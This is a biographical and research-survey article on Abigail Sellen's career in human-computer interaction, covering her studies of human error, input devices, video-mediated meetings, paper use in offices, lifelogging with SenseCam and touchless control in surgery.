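# Abigail Sellen: career, research and honours

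## Toronto and San Diego: psychology, engineering and human error, to about 1991

Abigail Sellen is a cognitive scientist who studies how people use computers. She is a vice president and distinguished scientist at Microsoft Research Cambridge, in England, which she joined in June 2004. According to her Microsoft Research profile, *Abigail Sellen*, she earned a doctorate at the University of California, San Diego, did postdoctoral work at the University of Toronto, and spent seven years at EuroPARC, Xerox's laboratory in Cambridge, and six at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol. Before moving to England, she also worked for Xerox PARC in California, Bell Northern Research and Apple, where she was an intern during her doctorate.

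Most of her research belongs to human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and the design of systems that suit them. An HCI researcher might ask why people keep deleting the wrong file, and what change to the screen or keys would prevent it. The field draws on cognitive science and human factors engineering. Cognitive science treats memory, attention and action as information processing and studies how that processing works. Human factors engineering is the design of equipment around measured human abilities and limits, often with mathematical models of behaviour. Sellen trained in both, and the Royal Society's *Professor Abigail Sellen FRS* describes her as a cognitive psychologist and human factors engineer.

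Sellen took a first degree in psychology and then a master's in industrial engineering in Toronto. She was not yet drawn to computers. In a 2024 conversation with Huizinga on the Microsoft Research podcast *Ideas*, she recalled programming as an undergraduate in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation close to the machine's own, and described the experience as horrible.

The mathematics appealed to her more, and she credits her stepfather, John Senders, a psychologist and engineer who helped found human factors engineering. The University of Toronto notes that Senders had been a professor in the department that gave Sellen her master's. He taught her to think about modelling people as if they were machines. Sitting by a swimming pool, he would explain how to calculate how often somebody must look up at a baby heading for the water. In the simplest case, a baby four metres from the edge who crawls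 at half a metre a second needs at least eight seconds to reach it, so the next glance has to come within eight seconds. In a bank, he would ask her to estimate the average wait using queuing theory, which relates waiting times to how fast customers arrive and how fast the clerks serve them.

### Norman's laboratory

Sellen went to San Diego about 1984, by her own reckoning, to work with the psychologist Don Norman. Everyone there used computers and had email, but engineers had designed the machines for other engineers, and people struggled with them. Typing *rm* and an asterisk could delete all of a user's files. Norman and other psychologists in the laboratory wanted designers to start from how people act and what they want to do.

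Sellen remembers this as a radical idea, and gives Norman most of the credit for the birth of HCI. That is a former student's view, and Norman was not alone. Stuart Card, William English and Betty Burr had compared the mouse with other pointing devices in 1978. The San Diego group gave Sellen a reason, as a psychologist, to care about computers.

Alongside Norman's group, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton, Jay McClelland and others were using computers to model learning and memory. Cognitive psychologists at the time mostly drew flow charts, with information passing from box to box. Rumelhart and his colleagues instead built networks of simple units, with activity spreading along the connections between them, which they called parallel distributed processing. Sellen says this work produced back-propagation, a method that works backwards from a network's errors to adjust its connections. She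 remembers Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, walking into the seminar and talking about biologically inspired computing. She thought she was watching a breakthrough in psychology and had no idea that the work would lead to today's AI.

Sellen now says that psychologists were directly responsible for the present wave of AI. In 2017 she was more cautious, telling the ACM, the professional society for computing, that machine learning has its roots in cognitive psychology and models of human memory. The earlier claim is easier to defend, since engineers and much faster machines also contributed a good deal.

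### How people notice their own errors

Norman had been studying error for some years before Sellen arrived. In *Errors in Human Performance* (1980), he reported on research into the errors of highly skilled operators in complex, demanding systems. His *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) presented the theory that matters most for Sellen's thesis and examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection.

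Norman defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. He explains slips using schemas, organised units of memory that can each direct part of an action. An intention such as driving home is a parent schema, which activates child schemas for steering, braking and following the route. Each schema has a level of activation and a set of conditions that trigger it. The situation need not match those conditions exactly, and the more active the schema, the looser the match can be.

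In Norman's example, a person drives to the fish shop along almost the same road as the way home. The turning for the shop needs a separate schema. If that schema is not active enough when the driver reaches the turning, the driver follows the stronger habit and goes home instead. Slips can also begin earlier, when a person misreads the situation or forms too vague an intention, or later, when something triggers the right schema at the wrong moment.

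To catch a slip, a person must compare what happened with what they meant to happen. Norman thought this was difficult because the intention is abstract ("drive home") and the action is a series of limb movements, so people need to check themselves at several levels at once. He had little evidence on how people do this, because most collectors of slips had not recorded how the person discovered the error, and his own notes had gaps.

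Sellen sought that missing information in her doctoral thesis, "Mechanisms of human error and human error detection" (1990). *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998), a later study of pilots' errors, summarises the thesis's design and figures. Seventy-five people reported all the errors they made through the day and how they noticed them. For each report, Sellen then asked what information had revealed the error and what the person had compared that information with.

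The most common form was outcome-based detection, in which a person sees a result that clashes with what they expected or looks like a familiar error. It accounted for 39.5% of all the errors. Action-based detection, in which the person notices something about the action itself, accounted for 11.2%. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a typist who knows that a finger has gone astray without looking at the screen. In 7.6% of cases the environment blocked the action, as a lock does when someone tries the wrong key. Sellen calls this a limiting function. Another person had to step in for 15.6%. The other 26.2% were lapses, in which people forgot to do something and later remembered, and Sellen set these aside as a different process.

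One of Norman's cases shows how the scheme works. A woman with an empty glass and an empty coffee cup in front of her meant to pour orange juice into the glass but poured it into the cup. Norman classes this as a description error because her intention was perhaps no more exact than "fill the container in front of me", which fitted both. Action-based detection failed because her hand movements were correct for pouring. She drank the juice without noticing the mistake and saw the remains in the cup only when she wanted coffee. In Sellen's terms, this is outcome-based detection after a long delay. A lid on the cup would have acted as a limiting function and stopped her at once.

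Sellen and Norman also distinguish noticing that something is wrong from working out what it is and putting it right. The woman might have seen an orange film in the cup without knowing how it got there. A person can also know exactly what is going wrong and carry on. In *The Psychology of Slips* (1992), they quote somebody who planned to lock the door but leave the chain off, and who put the chain on while thinking all along that this was not the plan.

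Mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong, are harder to catch than slips. Blavier and colleagues give the example of someone who boils the water before putting it into a coffee machine. The action matches the intention, so the person can detect the error only from the outcome.

The percentages deserve some caution. Norman had refused to publish any for his own collection because people are selective about what they write down, and a diary cannot contain an error that nobody noticed. Unlike Sellen's diaries, the aviation reports that Alexander analysed contain few slips, and most of their lapses and mistakes came to light only because air traffic control intervened. Part of the difference must come from the reporting, since pilots seem to correct their slips before there is anything worth reporting. Still, the 15.6% of diary errors that needed another person to detect them is probably a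 poor guide to settings where errors are dangerous. Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), which draws on a diary collection of nearly 600 errors, makes a modest claim for the categories, offering them as a general descriptive framework.

### Apple, and back to Toronto

In the late 1980s Sellen took an internship at Apple. According to *Meet the changemakers*, a Royal Society booklet about women in innovation, this changed the course of her career, turning her towards the psychology of designing computer experiences. In the 2024 podcast, Sellen dates the change to her time in Norman's laboratory. The two accounts are compatible if she found the idea in San Diego and got her first chance to work on it in a company at Apple, though this explanation appears in neither source.

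At Apple she also met Bill Buxton again. They had first met at the University of Toronto, where Sellen, then a graduate student, told him that the experiment he was describing was badly designed, and he wanted to hear more. They started working together at Apple, and she names Buxton, Senders and Norman as her three big influences.

After her doctorate, she joined Buxton, Ron Baecker and Marilyn Tremaine in Toronto as a postdoctoral researcher at the Dynamic Graphics Project. They were building a media space, a network of always-available audio and video links between offices. Video later became her main subject at EuroPARC. Two experiments from the Toronto group were on a more basic subject, the movements of hands and feet.

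### Pointing and dragging

Macintosh users deleted a file by pointing at its icon, pressing the mouse button and dragging the icon to a picture of a dustbin. Researchers had measured pointing many times but had hardly measured dragging. In *A Comparison of Input Devices in Elemental Pointing and Dragging Tasks*, MacKenzie, Sellen and Buxton (1991) treated dragging as pointing with the button held down and tested whether the same law describes both.

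The law is Fitts's law, published by Paul Fitts in 1954, which predicts how long a person takes to reach a target. MacKenzie and colleagues used this form:

MT = a + b log₂(A/W + 1)

MT is the movement time, A the distance to the target and W the target's width. The logarithm is the index of difficulty, in bits. The constants a and b differ between devices, and the experimenter finds them by fitting a straight line to measured times.

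Twelve people from a local college, eleven of them men, used a mouse, a trackball and a stylus with a tablet. They moved back and forth between two targets, either clicking on each or dragging an object from one to the other. Each person made 4,800 moves over three days, covering four distances between targets and four target widths, with five sessions for each combination of device and task.

| Device | Pointing time | Dragging time | Pointing errors | Dragging errors |
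|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 674 ms | 916 ms | 3.5% | 10.8% |
| Stylus and tablet | 665 ms | 802 ms | 4.0% | 13.6% |
| Trackball | 1,101 ms | 1,284 ms | 3.9% | 17.3% |

Dragging was slower and much less accurate than pointing on every device, but Fitts's law fitted it nearly as well. For an icon 16 pixels wide and 256 pixels away, A/W is 16 and the index of difficulty, log₂(A/W + 1), is about 4.09 bits. For pointing with the mouse, a was −107 ms and b was 223 ms per bit, so the predicted time is −107 + 223 × 4.09, or about 805 ms. For dragging with the mouse, the constants were 135 ms and 249 ms per bit, which gives about 1,153 ms. The same drag with the trackball would take nearly two and a half seconds. Designers can also use the formula to choose an icon's size, since doubling the width in this example reduces the predicted pointing time with the mouse to about 600 ms.

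MacKenzie and colleagues ranked the devices by 1/b, the number of bits a person handles per second, and on that measure the mouse beat the stylus at dragging, 4.0 to 3.6. The ranking leaves out the constant a. When both constants are included, their equations, which already adjust for the different error rates, predict a faster time with the stylus for any drag of less than 6 bits, which covers nearly all of the experiment. The mouse's lead in dragging is therefore less certain than the ranking suggests. The trackball was clearly the worst, because the thumb had to hold the button down while the fingers of the same hand rolled the ball, and people kept dropping what they were dragging.

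### Mode errors and the foot pedal

Holding a button down makes people slower and less accurate, but it may also help them remember what they are doing. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) tested this in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*. A mode error is an action that suits one state of a system but is made while the system is in another. Norman had classed mode errors among the slips that begin with misreading the situation. In the text editor vi, which was notorious for them, pressing j moves the cursor down in one mode and types a j in the other.

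For the first experiment they recruited twelve experienced vi users and twelve people who had never used it. Each participant had to find the words in capitals in a text and insert "errorerror" after every one. Every few seconds a second computer beeped, and the participant had to turn to it and click on a number before going back to the editor. By then it was easy to have forgotten which mode the editor was in. Every participant worked under four conditions. Participants changed mode either with two keys or by holding down a piano's sustain pedal while they inserted text, and in half the conditions the whole screen turned dark pink during insertion.

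The pedal and the pink screen both reduced mode errors. The choice between pedal and keys explained 11.0% to 15.6% of the variation in errors, depending on how strictly errors are counted, and the colour explained 4.1% to 4.8%. People using the pedal also got back to work faster after an interruption, while the colour made no difference to that. Sellen and colleagues point out that such comparisons depend on how strong the experimenters make each signal, and that a flashing screen might have worked better or might just have been distracting.

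The second experiment, with fifteen experienced users, tested whether the pedal worked because people held it down or merely because it gave the job to a foot while the hands were busy typing. It added a latching pedal, which people pressed once to start inserting and again to stop. The held pedal produced far fewer mode errors than either the latching pedal or the keyboard, so its benefit did not come merely from using a foot. The latching pedal did better than the keyboard only if errors included the extra Escape keystrokes that experts often made to be sure of the mode; otherwise there was no difference. Eleven of the fifteen liked the held pedal best.

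This evidence suggests that people make fewer mode errors when they have to keep a mode going by their own effort. The Shift key works in this way, and Sellen and colleagues expected a latching control such as Caps Lock to cause more errors. They also count dragging with the mouse button down as an example. This links the two Toronto experiments, because the muscular effort that slows a drag also lets the user feel that the drag is still going on. The trackball and the pedal suggest that users could get this benefit with fewer drawbacks if they held the mode with a part of the body that has nothing else to do. It is less clear how far this applies outside the laboratory. The sessions lasted an hour or so, and some people thought that a foot would eventually tire. Sellen and colleagues acknowledged that a pedal is not much use to someone with a portable computer on an aeroplane, and they left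 open what to do when a program has more than two modes.

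## Xerox EuroPARC and HP Labs Bristol: video meetings, paper and mobile work, about 1991 to 2004

Sellen moved to Cambridge about 1991 to join EuroPARC. She held a joint appointment at the Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit, also in Cambridge, and was a research fellow at Darwin College. About 1998 she left for Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol, where her research included appliance design, use of the Web and mobile technology.

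The only firm date for this period is its end, June 2004. The other dates are counted back from it, using the lengths of time Microsoft Research gives for the two posts, and Sellen's publications are consistent with them. By May 1992 she was giving EuroPARC and the psychology unit as her addresses, and the conference programme from ACM (1998) still lists her at Xerox. The Darwin fellowship also seems to date from the Xerox years.

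### Hydra and the four-way meeting

Sellen continued her video research from Toronto. Video meetings between four people in four places usually showed each person in a quarter of every screen. Each participant had a single camera, so they seemed to be looking in much the same direction whichever picture they looked at. All the voices came from one loudspeaker, which made it harder to follow one person when two were talking.

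Sellen, Buxton and the Toronto firm Arnott Design Group built a system called Hydra to deal with this. Each person sat facing three small units, one for each absent colleague, and every unit had its own camera, screen and loudspeaker. Software kept the seating consistent, as if everyone were at one table. If Ann faces Bob and has Carol on her right, Carol must appear on Bob's left. When Ann turns to Carol's unit, Carol sees Ann turn to face her, and Bob sees Ann turn towards Carol.

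Sellen (1992), in *Speech Patterns in Video-Mediated Conversations*, compared Hydra with the split screen and with an ordinary table in one room. Twelve groups of four people, nearly all strangers to each other, held three 16-minute debates, one in each setting, on smoking in public, compulsory drug testing and censorship of the news. Headset microphones recorded when each person was speaking. To count as taking a turn, a person had to start speaking alone and go at least 1.5 seconds without interruption. Sellen (1995), in *Remote Conversations*, analysed the same debates more fully:

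| Average per debate | Same room | Split screen | Hydra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 62.6 | 64.1 | 68.7 |
| Length of a turn | 15.9 s | 16.5 s | 16.6 s |
| Gap between speakers | −0.46 s | 0.04 s | 0.25 s |
| Interruptions | 31.0 | 24.3 | 20.4 |
| Explicit handovers | 2.7 | 5.0 | 6.8 |

A negative gap means the next speaker started before the previous one finished. In an explicit handover, the speaker names the next person, asks "What do you think?" or ends with a tag such as "isn't it?"

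Sellen had expected people on video to take fewer and longer turns, with the talkative ones dominating. She measured dominance with a formula from information theory:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is person i's share of the turns. H is 0 if one person takes every turn and 2 if four people share them equally. If one person takes half the turns and the others a sixth each, H is about 1.79. H averaged 1.83 in the same room, 1.82 on the split screen and 1.83 with Hydra, so video made no visible difference to how evenly people shared the turns.

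The differences were in how one speaker gave way to the next. People in the same room spoke at the same time more often and handed over less formally than people on either video system. They also interrupted more, though that difference was statistically significant only in comparison with Hydra. Sellen took interruptions as a sign of involvement. Participants rated the same-room debates as more interactive, and many said that video made them feel distanced.

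Hydra was supposed to bring people closer to the same-room pattern, but on these measures it did not. It did allow side or parallel conversations, which happened six times with Hydra, five times in the same room and never on the split screen. At least three times on the split screen, the discussion broke down because nobody knew whom a speaker meant by "you". Two thirds of the participants preferred Hydra. The test may have put Hydra at a disadvantage, since the screens were only 8 to 12 centimetres across and the budget covered finished units in just one of the four rooms. Participants also wanted a mirror, because they could not tell how they looked to the others.

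In a further experiment with twelve new groups, Sellen compared the split screen with sound alone and with LiveWire, a system that showed everyone the current speaker. Removing the picture made no significant difference to turns, interruptions or handovers. This was evidence against the psychologist D. R. Rutter's argument that people become more formal as they lose social cues. Sellen concluded that sharing a room mattered, rather than the number of cues.

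That conclusion goes somewhat further than the design allows. No group talked both in one room and by sound alone. Both experiments used the split screen, but it produced 24.3 interruptions per debate in one set of groups and 10.3 in the other. A sample of twelve groups could also miss a moderate effect. The results apply only to good connections. An earlier study by K. M. Cohen found almost twice as many changes of speaker face to face as on video, but Cohen's video link had a 0.7-second delay, which Sellen thinks very likely explains the difference.

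Most participants still wanted a picture, and 73% preferred the split screen, 17% LiveWire and 10% sound alone. They wanted to see how others, including those who were not speaking, reacted to their arguments. LiveWire prevented this, and it also switched the picture to anyone who coughed.

### Privacy and the camera in the Commons

EuroPARC had its own media space, RAVE, with a camera, screen, microphone and loudspeaker in every office. People could glance into a colleague's office for a few seconds, make a video call or leave two offices connected for long periods. They tended to forget the long connections, and could easily forget that a colleague whose camera was off could still see them.

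Victoria Bellotti, a colleague at EuroPARC, worked with Sellen on this kind of accidental intrusion, which they thought had received much less attention than deliberate spying. In *Design for Privacy in Ubiquitous Computing Environments*, Bellotti and Sellen (1993) said designers should ask what feedback people get about their personal information and what control they have over it. They wanted designers to ask both questions about capture (what the system picks up), construction (how it stores or processes the material), accessibility (who can get at it) and purposes (what those people want it for).

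They tried this out on the camera in the Commons, EuroPARC's reading and meeting area. Anybody on RAVE could watch its picture for as long as they liked.

| | Feedback to people in the Commons | Their control |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A monitor beside the camera showed them the picture | They could stay out of view or cover the lens |
| Construction | Nothing on the equipment showed whether anyone was recording | No technical control; laboratory policy required a warning before recording |
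| Accessibility | A sign warned that someone might be watching, but not who | No technical control; custom limited what viewers did |
| Purposes | None; people had to guess from what they knew of their colleagues | Social pressure only |

The sign was a sweatshirt on a mannequin called Toby that held the camera. It read "I may be a dummy but I'm watching you!" The camera had been inside Toby's head until some visitors thought the laboratory was hiding it. People covered the lens for the weekly step-aerobics class.

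The table shows that the laboratory had dealt with capture but relied on good manners for most of the rest. Bellotti and Sellen suggested a light to show when a service was collecting the picture, but worried that nobody would notice it. They also considered projecting the viewers' faces on the wall, which would tell people who was watching but would also put the viewers on display. Some newcomers gave up on RAVE because its cautious default refused their connections until each colleague had allowed them, and most colleagues forgot.

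Staff at EuroPARC knew roughly how RAVE worked and trusted one another, and they mostly did not worry about privacy, but many visitors were uneasy. Designers can use the framework to see where people lack control, but it offers only social control over the purposes for which information is used, and social control is weakest where people have most reason to worry.

### Paper at the International Monetary Fund

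By the mid-1990s, media spaces had not lived up to their early promise. Heath, Luff and Sellen (1995), in *From Video-mediated Communication to Technologies for Collaboration*, blamed designers' limited understanding of what people do when they work together. Video systems mostly showed faces, but in an earlier study with William Gaver, the three researchers had found that people with a choice of views looked at documents and objects more often than at each other.

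Many office documents were still on paper after thirty years of searching for alternatives. Sellen and Richard Harper, a EuroPARC colleague who became her most frequent co-author, studied why. Their main site was the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Washington, which lends to member countries in financial difficulty. It had about 3,000 staff, 900 of them economists, and all of them had networked computers.

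*Paper as an Analytic Resource for the Design of New Technologies* (Sellen and Harper, 1997) drew on six months of fieldwork and interviews with 138 people. Twenty-five of them also logged their work for five days in May 1995 and went through the log with a researcher each evening. The economists spent 71% of their authoring time editing and reviewing, and 29% drafting. When they revised their own sections on screen, they had paper beside them 89% of the time, usually other sections of the same report or reports from earlier years. They always marked up other people's drafts on paper. Paper was also used in review meetings, alongside a computer 18% of the time.

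Sellen and Harper explain this by affordances, the uses that an object's properties make possible. Ink marks on a printed draft stand out from the text, and the author can decide which changes to make. People around a desk can see which page a colleague has turned to or put aside, which helps them keep to the same point. Economists also delivered important reports to the reviewing department by hand, so they could explain anything unusual and stay on good terms with the reviewers. One deputy chief thought the job "too important to leave to email".

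The percentages come from a log study of sixteen economists, only eight of whom gave complete data. Sellen and Harper had also picked an organisation whose work depended heavily on documents, and they thought paper would matter less where the analysis was easier. They acknowledged that their employer, Xerox, was not neutral, because paper was a major source of its revenue.

### Reading on paper and on screen

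The fieldwork showed that economists printed whatever they needed to understand properly. In *A Comparison of Reading Paper and On-Line Documents* (1997), Kenton O'Hara and Sellen tried to find out why by asking ten colleagues to summarise a four-page magazine article in 200 to 300 words. Five worked entirely on paper and five in Microsoft Word on a large screen. The researchers filmed the participants, then played back parts of the film and asked them what they had been doing.

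The people who read on paper wrote as they read. They underlined, put asterisks in the margin and used thicker lines for more important passages, which helped them skim the article the second time. Four of the five people who read on screen said they would have marked a paper copy. Only one tried marking the article in Word, after rearranging the toolbar to draw boxes around text, and found it slow. People also disliked that underlining a passage changed the article itself.

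Paper let people use both hands. They kept a finger in one page while looking for another, or started to lift a page before they had reached the end of it. They remembered that a fact was in the middle column of the third page and went straight there. All five spread out the sheets, and most looked back and forth between the article and their notes as they wrote. On screen, people had to scroll with one hand and wait for the pictures to load. They could not type in a window without bringing it to the front, where it might cover the one they were reading.

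O'Hara and Sellen did not time the readers or mark the summaries, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether paper led to better work. They did find out why people preferred paper, and none of the reasons concerned the sharpness of the screen. Designers could address most of them, and O'Hara and Sellen suggested pen input, a separate layer for notes, scrolling that moves the text as the user drags, and larger screens. *Supporting Memory for Spatial Location while Reading from Small Displays* (O'Hara, Sellen and Bentley, 1999) then showed that a carefully designed screen could restore readers' memory for where they had seen something, which ordinary scrolling undermines.

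### *The Myth of the Paperless Office*

Sellen and Harper brought this work together in *The Myth of the Paperless Office*, which MIT Press published in 2001, when Sellen was at HP. They argue that people keep using paper because it suits certain tasks well, and that a digital replacement will succeed only if it also supports those tasks, though it can do so in a different way. An office that simply bans paper will lose that support. The book won an IEEE award in 2002 for distinguished literary contribution to engineering.

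Sellen does not see the book as a defence of paper, though it is easy to read it that way. She told ACM that she and Harper did not think the paperless office was a bad idea. They wanted designers to learn from paper. One of her examples is leaving a document on someone's chair as a request to read it. Unlike with an email, everybody else in the room can see the request.

Office paper use in rich countries has fallen since the book came out, which conflicts more with its title than with its argument. As ACM's interviewer noted, the book reported that email increases an organisation's paper use by 40%. That makes sense if email brings people more documents while their screens are still poor for reading. Once they have better screens, they no longer need to print those documents. By about 2011 there was evidence that pen-based tablets could match or even beat paper for reading with a pen in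 hand. In 1997 Sellen and Harper had expected dictionaries and manuals to move to screens quickly, and long documents that people read reflectively to be among the last to move.

A fall in total paper use cannot settle the matter, though, because habit would explain it just as well. Perhaps people who grew up with paper kept printing, and younger colleagues never started. Sellen and Harper began by doubting that inertia kept offices on paper, but they admitted that they had not yet looked at personal preference or differences between generations. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing which documents people stopped printing first, and whether older staff also stopped once they had a good tablet. If offices gave up paper for close reading and joint review before any device supported those tasks well, that would count against the argument.

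### Web use and mobile work at HP

At HP, Sellen continued to study ordinary work before suggesting technology for it. For *How Knowledge Workers Use the Web* (2002), Sellen, Rachel Murphy and Kate Shaw went through two days of Web use with each of 24 people whose jobs consisted largely of handling information. They sorted this use into six activities: finding a particular fact, gathering information on a broader question, browsing, making transactions, communicating, and housekeeping, such as keeping Web pages up to date.

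The difference between finding and gathering matters most for design. A fast search is enough for someone who wants a phone number, but someone choosing a supplier has to compare several pages, keep the useful ones and perhaps come back the next day. That is much closer to what the IMF economists did with paper spread over a desk. However, two days could easily be too short to capture longer pieces of research.

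Sellen also worked with Mark Perry, O'Hara, Barry Brown and Harper on *Dealing with Mobility* (2001), a study of people who travelled for work. Companies were selling mobile technology as access to anything, anytime and anywhere. The travellers could not tell in advance what they would need or what equipment they would find when they arrived, so they took more documents than they expected to use, often on paper, which needs no socket or network. The extra documents also gave them something to do in "dead time", such as a wait at an airport. When they lacked a document, they might use a mobile phone to ask a colleague at the office to find and fax it. They also phoned to keep up with what was happening there.

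## Microsoft Research Cambridge: from researcher to deputy director and Fellow of the Royal Society, 2004 to 2021

At EuroPARC and HP, Sellen had mostly studied people at work. After joining Microsoft Research Cambridge in June 2004, she turned to the home as part of the computer-mediated living group, which was made up of psychologists, sociologists, computer scientists, hardware engineers and designers. Sellen, Banks and colleagues describe the group's aims in *The Computer-mediated Living Group, Microsoft Research Cambridge* as building new technologies, mapping out new areas for design and finding different ways to look at human behaviour. Sellen thought researchers could not discover what people needed just by asking them, and had to watch what people did and work out what they might value.

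Richard Harper, who had written with Sellen about paper in offices, continued to work with her. Lancaster University's *Professor Abigail Sellen* lists their joint papers on HomeNote, a screen for leaving messages at home, and on the Whereabouts Clock, which showed roughly where each family member was. Sellen and Harper also worked with Richard Banks, a designer, to study bereavement and how families might inherit digital belongings. Siân Lindley, a psychologist, worked with Sellen and Harper on how older people keep in touch, and later on how people use the Web in everyday life. Kenton O'Hara, who had compared paper and screens with Sellen at EuroPARC, joined her in studying how people talk about photographs over a meal and how they control computers by gesture. Steve Hodges, an engineer, worked with her on fridge magnets with added electronics and on a wearable camera called SenseCam.

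### SenseCam and memory

SenseCam was a camera that hung around the neck and took still pictures by itself. Lyndsay Williams invented it at the Cambridge laboratory, and it was one of several new devices for lifelogging, the automatic recording of a person's daily life. Enthusiasts expected such recordings to help people remember their past but had little evidence beyond anecdotes. Sellen, Fogg and colleagues (2007), in *Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?*, tested the idea on 19 undergraduates.

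The students wore the camera from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on two consecutive days. It took a picture when its sensors detected a change in light or infrared radiation, and otherwise every 90 seconds, for an average of 643 pictures a day. The students also had to choose and take at least 40 pictures a day by pressing a button, as if keeping a visual journal. The days just before and after, when they had no camera, served as controls.

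The researchers tested each student's memory of one camera day and one control day after about three days, and of the other two days after about ten. The student had two minutes to write down the events of half a day. They marked each event "remember" if they could relive it in the mind's eye, "know" if they had worked out that it must have happened, as with a music lesson every Tuesday, or "guess". The student then put ten shuffled pictures in order, their own for a camera day and somebody else's for a control day, and had two more minutes to add events. Ten of the students came back after four months for a similar test without the ordering task.

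Those ten students "remembered" more extra events after seeing their own pictures than after seeing another student's. The automatic pictures also worked better than those the students chose to take, the opposite of what Sellen and her colleagues had predicted. They suggested that people photograph moments they would remember anyway, so seeing the picture adds little.

Students' own pictures helped them infer "known" events about as much after four months as after three days. The number of extra remembered events, by contrast, seemed to fall over the same period, but not by a statistically significant amount (p < .07).

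Nobody could check whether the events had really happened, but the researchers did know the true order of the pictures. They scored the ordering task with Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of pictures in the right order and D the number in the wrong order. Ten pictures make 45 pairs, and random ordering gives an average tau of zero. Students did no better than chance with other people's pictures, so they must have used knowledge of their own lives to order their own. The paper describes them as very good at this, which seems too strong because their average tau was no higher than about 0.4, or roughly 70% of pairs in the right order.

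Sellen and colleagues point out that the design was flawed because wearing the camera was itself memorable. Friends commented on it, and funny things happened while the students were taking pictures. Even before seeing any pictures, the students remembered more from camera days than from control days, for which they remembered almost nothing after four months. Since students saw their own pictures only for camera days, the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of an unusual day. The comparison between automatic and chosen pictures avoids this problem because both kinds came from the same days.

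### The case against recording everything

In 2010 Sellen and the psychologist Steve Whittaker published a critique of lifelogging. They mainly criticised "total capture", the attempt to record as much of a life as possible. Its best-known advocate, Gordon Bell, also worked for Microsoft. Bell had hoarded stacks of old paper files and eventually digitised them because he thought that "someday, for some reason" he would need to find at least one of them again (Xconomy, *Microsoft’s Kin Phones Resurrect the Lifelogging Debate*, 2010).

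Sellen and Whittaker answered that no system can record everything, so designers have to choose in any case, and that a bigger archive makes it harder to find what matters. They wanted designers to start from the things people actually forget. They listed five purposes that a lifelog might serve:

- recollecting a past experience, for example to work out where you left your keys
- reminiscing, for pleasure or sentiment
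- retrieving a particular document or message
- reflecting on patterns in your life, such as how much you exercise
- remembering intentions, such as taking a pill or going to an appointment

A system that is good for one of these may be useless for another. For example, someone who keeps forgetting to buy milk needs a reminder near the shop, which a complete record of past shopping trips will not provide. Sellen and Whittaker cited evidence that people find it harder to remember what they intend to do than what they have done, yet nearly all lifelogging systems dealt with the past.

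They also objected to the phrase "digital memories", because a photograph of a lunch is only a cue. It may help you remember the lunch, or it may only lead you to conclude that you were there. This is the distinction between remembering and knowing from the SenseCam experiment.

Their evidence that people rarely use such archives came mostly from collections that people had chosen to keep. When Whittaker and Daniela Petrelli asked people with large digital collections to pick the objects at home that held memories for them, less than 2% of the objects they chose were digital. Other researchers had found that people with thousands of digital photographs never looked at most of them. Better search tools did not seem to change this, since people rarely used desktop search.

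Supporters of lifelogging have some good replies. People seldom look at their insurance documents, but those documents are still worth keeping. Sellen and Whittaker accepted that low use does not prove low value, and that SenseCam could help people with serious memory problems. The 2007 experiment also supports the case for lifelogging, because the pictures nobody had chosen to take were the better cues. Sellen and Whittaker overstated one of the experiment's results. They wrote that the pictures' power to help people recollect fell rapidly after only three months, but the experiment tested people at four months and did not establish a decline.

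People can also use the pictures without searching a huge archive years later. In *The effects of end-of-day picture review* (2011), undergraduates wore a SenseCam for five days and reviewed the day's pictures on two of the evenings. The review improved their later performance on picture-based memory tests. People also have reasons other than accuracy to keep a lifelog. Harper (2007), in *Thanks for the memory*, found that SenseCam pictures did not match what people remembered of their days, but people delighted in them and made evocative stories out of ordinary events.

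The critique is therefore strong against the claim that a complete record could replace memory, but weaker against keeping a record at all. If storage is cheap and recording takes no effort, Bell loses little by keeping everything. Sellen and Whittaker's best answer is that the effort comes later, in maintaining the archive and finding things in it. They did not discuss privacy, which they considered too large a subject for the article, though it matters a good deal for a camera that photographs everyone its wearer meets.

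### Touchless control in the operating theatre

Surgeons repairing an aorta, the body's main artery, steer wires and tubes through it by watching X-ray images on a screen. They often need to move or enlarge an image, but a keyboard or mouse is not sterile. They can ask an assistant to do it, but giving instructions is slow, and surgeons often make sense of an image by moving it themselves. They can also take off their gloves and scrub again afterwards, which takes time. Some pull the surgical gown over their hand and work the mouse through it, which is risky in more invasive operations.

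Sellen, O'Hara and others at Microsoft worked on a system that let surgeons do this by gesture and voice. The London hospital trust Guy's and St Thomas' says in *First for touchless technology in vascular surgery* (2012) that King's College London wrote the imaging software and Gerardo Gonzalez, a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft from Lancaster University, developed the touchless control. The system used Kinect, Microsoft's motion sensor for video games. Kinect projects a known pattern of infrared light into the room and works out the distance to each point from how the pattern deforms. Software then picks out the human bodies and reduces each to a stick figure whose hands it can follow.

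It was difficult to distinguish a command from the other movements people make near a screen. *Touchless Interaction in Surgery* describes several attempts. The team first had surgeons wave the right hand to take control, but the software sometimes mistook the start of the wave for a different gesture. Next they had surgeons hold their hands still for a few seconds to lock the image. That had worked elsewhere, but surgeons naturally pause to inspect an image or point at part of it. In the end surgeons switched control on and off with a spoken command. While control was on, they could draw their arms in towards the body to reposition them without moving the image.

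The choice of gestures also depended on the operation. Surgeons usually enlarge or shift an image when they can put their instruments down, so those gestures used both hands. Fading the 3D model overlaid on the X-ray needed only one hand, because surgeons may be holding a catheter, a thin tube inside the artery, when they want to do it. To mark a point on the image, they pointed with one hand and spoke. Gestures had to stay in front of the body between the hips and the chest, because reaching outside that area risks contamination. The system gave each member of the team a pair of coloured cursors, so several people could point things out while one controlled the image.

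These problems resemble the mode errors that Sellen had studied in Toronto, because a movement that is harmless in one state becomes a command in another. Drawing in the arms is somewhat like using the foot pedal, since the surgeon's posture determines whether the image moves. The spoken command is more like Caps Lock, because the surgeon has to rely on the screen to know whether control is on.

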